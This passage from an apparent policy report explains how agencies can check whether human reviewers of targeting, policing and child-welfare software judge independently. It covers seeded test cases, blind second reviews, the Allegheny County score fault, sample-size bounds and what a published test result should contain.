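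Inspectors would also need access to some very secret sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspections of military production sites could be possible in two to four years, but expects a lack of political will and the loss of privacy to be large barriers. Inspecting targeting software could be even more sensitive, because its records reveal where an army plans to strike and how it gathers intelligence.

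The recent history of arms-control verification isn't encouraging. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms-control agreements and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The current talks on autonomous weapons don't yet include anything like sealed records. *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft by the governments' expert group (the GGE on LAWS), requires only internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. A later draft added requirements for traceability, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). In November 2026, countries agreed to spend two years developing an instrument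 but didn't decide whether it would be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

The December draft, like the May 2025 one, leaves out software that recommends targets to people. Blanchard and Bruun suggest governments could add decision-support systems to these talks, start separate ones or take no specific approach. They recommend that governments consider whether a dedicated process is needed.

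### What each outsider can see

A supplier, a national inspector and a foreign state have very different access:

| | Supplier | National inspector | Foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rule | Its own code, but perhaps not the customer's changes | Code, settings and tests, if the law grants access | What the other state agrees to demonstrate |
| Individual approvals | Only what the customer shares or the supplier's servers record | The full log, and staff to question | Digests, and perhaps some records after an incident |
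| Model and threshold | The model it delivered, but not always the threshold | Both | Proof that they match a secret commitment |
| Actions missing from the log | Very little | Custody, flight and munitions records | Strikes visible by satellite, but not who approved them |

The national inspector can check the most, particularly where the evidence is outside the software. But the inspector needs clearance, technical skill and independence from the agency. If the same minister controls the agency, the inspector and the party holding the digests, that minister could pressure all three to ignore a violation.

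A supplier whose contract limits how its software is used may be unable to tell whether the customer complies. For example, if Claude ran on a closed military network that sent no logs to Anthropic, the company could inspect its own model but not the approvals that followed. A foreign state sees less, but after a disputed attack, an earlier digest could still help it expose a false record.

Researchers and campaigners usually have no right of access. Radiya-Dixit designed her audit of police face recognition for people outside the police, but warns that the available information may limit its results. In 2022, she applied it to three British trials and found that none had ensured a reliable human in the loop. Outsiders can reach that conclusion when a force fails to document a safeguard, but they need the force's logs to find out whether officers follow a documented one.

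## Testing whether reviewers judge independently

A log can show that an officer opened and approved a file, but not whether the officer thought about it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to keep humans in control while weakening that control. To find out whether reviewers judge for themselves, an agency has to vary what they see and record how they respond.

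### Four tests

| Test | What the agency does | What it measures | Needs the true answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases | Places test items with known answers among real ones | How often reviewers reject wrong and correct recommendations | Yes |
| Swapped recommendations | Gives different reviewers the same case with different recommendations | How far the recommendation changes the answer | No |
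| Blind second review | Gives some cases to a person who sees neither the software's output nor the first answer | Whether the evidence alone leads to the same answer | No |
| Before and after | Records an opinion before the output appears and again afterwards | How often the output changes someone's mind | No |

Suppose an agency gives 20 old files to 30 analysts. For each file, a random half of the analysts see "recommended" and the others see "not recommended". If they approve 80% of files with the first label and 50% with the second, the label caused the 30-point difference, because the evidence is identical. The test works even when nobody knows whether the man in the file belonged to an armed group. With about 300 decisions under each label, it could reliably detect a shift of ten points. If each analyst's answers tend to be alike, the shift would have to be somewhat larger.

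Some shift is reasonable, since a sensible analyst gives weight to software that is usually right, but a large shift is more worrying when the file contains clear evidence against the recommendation.

A simpler version gives half the reviewers no recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people a pretrial case file with or without a risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

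A high rate of agreement in a blind second review can be misleading. If two reviewers each approve 95% of cases at random, they will agree about 90% of the time. The agency should report how far agreement exceeds the rate expected by chance, and the second review should include cases the first reviewer rejected.

Child welfare teams in Douglas County, Colorado, have used the West Point experiment's before-and-after method in real work. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of meetings about 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. Randomly chosen teams could open a score predicting whether the child would be removed from home within two years, but only after they had discussed the report and reached a view. The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report.

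The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. Staff ignored scores in the middle of the range and explained away those they disagreed with, often by saying the software gave too much weight to a family's history. They never questioned a score that matched their own judgment. These teams were clearly independent of the software, but the transcripts don't show whether they were right, and a team that never changed its mind would look perfectly independent while gaining nothing from the score.

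### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners with seeded cases. In threat image projection, a computer merges an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb from a library into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. It must place the item plausibly and match its colour and brightness to the rest of the image. The screener inspects the image as usual. When the screener reports the threat, the system immediately shows that it was fictional.

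The airport then calculates each screener's hit rate, the share of fictional threats they detected. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

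The hit rate doesn't include false alarms, so a screener who reported a threat in every bag would score 100%. A police force that copied the method would need to seed both pairs of similar-looking strangers that the screen presents as matches and true matches that an officer should accept.

Seeding can also reduce the misses that occur when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls. Only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with a T into 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms remained rare. In further experiments, seeding mainly helped people find targets that resembled the seeded ones. Officers who regularly face seeded lookalikes may therefore get better at spotting them but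 no better at noticing an outdated record. The officers' performance may also worsen if the seeding stops.

A second reader may help as much as inserting test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people check each scan.

Feedback on real cases can make people less watchful. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a face-matching experiment in which the rarity of mismatches affected people's decisions only when they learned whether their answers were correct, probably because this taught them how rare they were. Officers using live cameras get similar feedback, which nearly always confirms the alert. Feedback on seeded errors could counteract that effect by making errors seem more common.

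### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a near equivalent of a seeded test in real work. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on records such as a family's earlier contact with welfare services and the courts. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the screen marked the report for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

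The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the ones staff should have seen. Staff investigated 66% of all reports marked mandatory, but 57% of those marked mandatory in error.

Staff responded more clearly to scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. After investigation, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests staff had correctly recognised many families who needed help.

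Staff had not simply ignored the software. They investigated 58% of the highest-risk reports before its introduction and 71% afterwards.

The most likely explanation is that staff had information the software lacked. They knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. As long as they judged the case from the other evidence and gave the score limited weight, they didn't need to notice that it was wrong.

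Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) also analysed this fault, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, and were more cautious. They found that the errors were not random and that only 41 reports in their data were marked mandatory by mistake. If the earlier 57% came from a similar number of reports, its margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, so the gap between 57% and 66% could be due to chance.

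Fogliato and colleagues also found signs that staff investigated wrongly marked reports more often than similar unmarked ones, although the difference did not meet their strict standard for statistical significance. Both findings could be true if a wrong mark pushes staff towards an investigation, but less than a correct one does, because the rest of the file contradicts it.

The Allegheny result may not carry over to faster work. An officer responding to a live alert may have only the two images the software compared, and an analyst with three minutes may have only the old record that misled the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues also ask whether new staff who have always worked with a score would do as well. The study is good evidence for giving reviewers separate information and time to use it, but it doesn't show that reviewers who lack these would catch errors.

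### How many seeded cases are enough

Even if reviewers approve none of the seeded errors, they might approve some in a longer test. The 95% upper bound, *p*, is the approval rate at which a clean result from *n* seeded errors would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Seeded errors | Errors approved | 95% upper bound on the approval rate |
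|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

If reviewers catch all 60 seeded errors, the result puts an upper limit of about 5% on the share of errors they approve. Lowering that limit to 1% would require them to catch all of about 300 seeded errors. Seeding 300 errors would add only 0.1% to the retrospective face searches British police make in a year.

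The bound applies to the reviewers as a group. If 20 officers share 60 seeded errors, each gets three, and an officer who approves half of all errors has a one in eight chance of catching all three. To establish a 5% bound for each officer, the force would need 60 errors per officer, or 1,200 in total. The errors must also vary in type, because 60 pairs of lookalikes provide no evidence about how officers handle outdated records.

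### What the override rate can then show

Testers can use seeded cases to estimate two of the unknowns in the override-rate formula. Seeded errors give *s*, the chance that a reviewer rejects a wrong recommendation, and seeded correct cases give *f*, the chance that a reviewer rejects a correct one. The two hypothetical reviewers who both rejected 5% of recommendations would be easy to tell apart this way. Given 60 seeded errors, the perfect reviewer would reject all of them and the poor one about six.

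With *s* and *f* known, the agency can also estimate *q*, the share of recommendations that are wrong:

$$q = \frac{\text{override rate} - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose reviewers reject 140 of 200 seeded errors and 4 of 200 seeded correct cases, so *s* is 70% and *f* is 2%. If they reject 5.4% of real recommendations, *q* is 0.034/0.68, or 5%. Of every 1,000 real recommendations, 50 are wrong, and the reviewers catch 35 and approve 15. They also reject 19 correct ones.

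This estimate is sensitive to *f*. Four rejections in 200 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 5%, so *q* could be anywhere from under 1% to about 7%. An agency estimating the software's error rate this way may therefore need more correct test cases than wrong ones. The calculation also assumes that reviewers treat seeded and real cases alike.

The rates at which reviewers catch seeded errors and reject correct cases can help managers choose a remedy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) distinguishes a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong from their tendency to accept advice. Suppose two reviewers each catch half of the seeded errors, but one rejects 1% of correct cases and the other rejects 40%. The first can tell right advice from wrong fairly well but is reluctant to object, so managers could encourage more objections. The second does little better than guessing and needs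 training or better evidence.

### Recognisable and easy tests

Reviewers may behave differently if they recognise a test. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 airport test images. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. The figure was 65% when the fictional threat was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag.

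If screeners had caught all the unrealistic threats, their 88% hit rate would mean they caught about 82% of the others. An agency can check whether its test cases are recognisable by asking reviewers afterwards to guess which cases were tests. If they guess well, the agency should make the test cases more realistic or report results for the recognisable ones separately.

Seeded errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for working baggage screeners, compared with 12% in the airport test. The two figures come from different settings, so they can't show how much easier the seeded threats were, but the gap is a reason not to assume that test scores reflect performance in the field.

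Police could make test cases harder by using pairs of strangers whom their software has wrongly matched. Past mistakes are also a good source, but the known ones may be easier to spot than average because somebody noticed them. A seeded test will therefore probably overestimate how many real errors reviewers catch.

### Testing without putting anyone at risk

An army should keep seeded errors out of live targeting systems. Unlike a fictional gun in an X-ray image, a fictional target in a live military queue could lead to a real strike if an analyst approved it. A hidden label that blocks the order isn't enough protection, because one software fault could let the strike go ahead and kill people.

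An organisation can test its reviewers in exercises that use invented places and coordinates, on a separate network with no connection to weapons. It can also replay closed cases by giving analysts from another unit, who don't know the outcome, each file as it stood on the day of the original decision. In the barracks example, where a recent image shows signs of a clinic, some analysts would see the building labelled "military" and others would see no label. If those who see the label miss the signs much more often, the label is impairing their judgement.

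People may take more care in an exercise than in real work because they know it is a test, or less because nobody will die. The army can reduce the difference by matching the length of shifts, the number of items and the time allowed to those in real work. If analysts normally have three minutes per target at the end of a 12-hour shift, results from a quiet morning with 15 minutes per target would be a poor guide to their work.

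Police can insert test cases into live work more safely if the test stops at the operator's screen, before any description reaches officers on the street. They should use photographs of consenting volunteers, so that no innocent person acquires a false record. The ICO's *Human review* suggests a similar method called mystery shopping, in which an organisation deliberately provides misleading information to check that its reviewers' input is meaningful. The regulator lists this as an option rather than something it expects.

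### What a published result should contain

A force could publish a result like this invented one without revealing any of the test cases:

| Part of the result | Example |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | 48 of 60 operators, chosen at random |
| Sample | 300 wrong matches and 600 correct ones, among 90,000 real cases over six months |
| Error types | 150 lookalikes, 100 blurred images, 50 outdated records |
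| Workload | Median of 70 cases per shift |
| Time per item | Median of 50 seconds, with 10% of reviews under 12 seconds |
| Wrong matches rejected | 270 of 300 (90%, with a 95% margin from 86% to 93%) |
| Correct matches rejected | 18 of 600 (3%, with a margin from 2% to 5%) |
| Wrong matches rejected, by group | Black women: 13 of 30. Everyone else: 257 of 270 |

In this example, operators caught 90% of wrong matches on average, but only 43% of those involving Black women. With 30 cases from that group, the true rate could be between about 25% and 63%, so the force should repeat the test with more of them. It should also break down the results by error type and time of shift, because operators might catch nearly all the lookalikes but few of the outdated records, or miss more errors when tired.

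The ICO expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance in a test plan. Setting the target before the test prevents an agency from choosing a pass mark that fits the result. The agency should also report who prepared the cases and whether the reviewers' own managers ran the test.

Some tests should begin before the software makes its selection. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which is about oversight of AI agents, proposes measuring the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers, as well as the time from an agent's action to the remedy. For passenger screening, an agency could add 100 fictional smugglers' booking records to a copy of the system. If the software flags 80 and officials forward 72 of those, the whole process has missed 28, of which the software missed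 20 and the officials eight.

The agency also needs to repeat the tests, because reviewers' habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's research on Kentucky judges, who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. A result from a system's launch month may therefore be out of date a year later, and a new model, threshold or screen design is a reason to test sooner.
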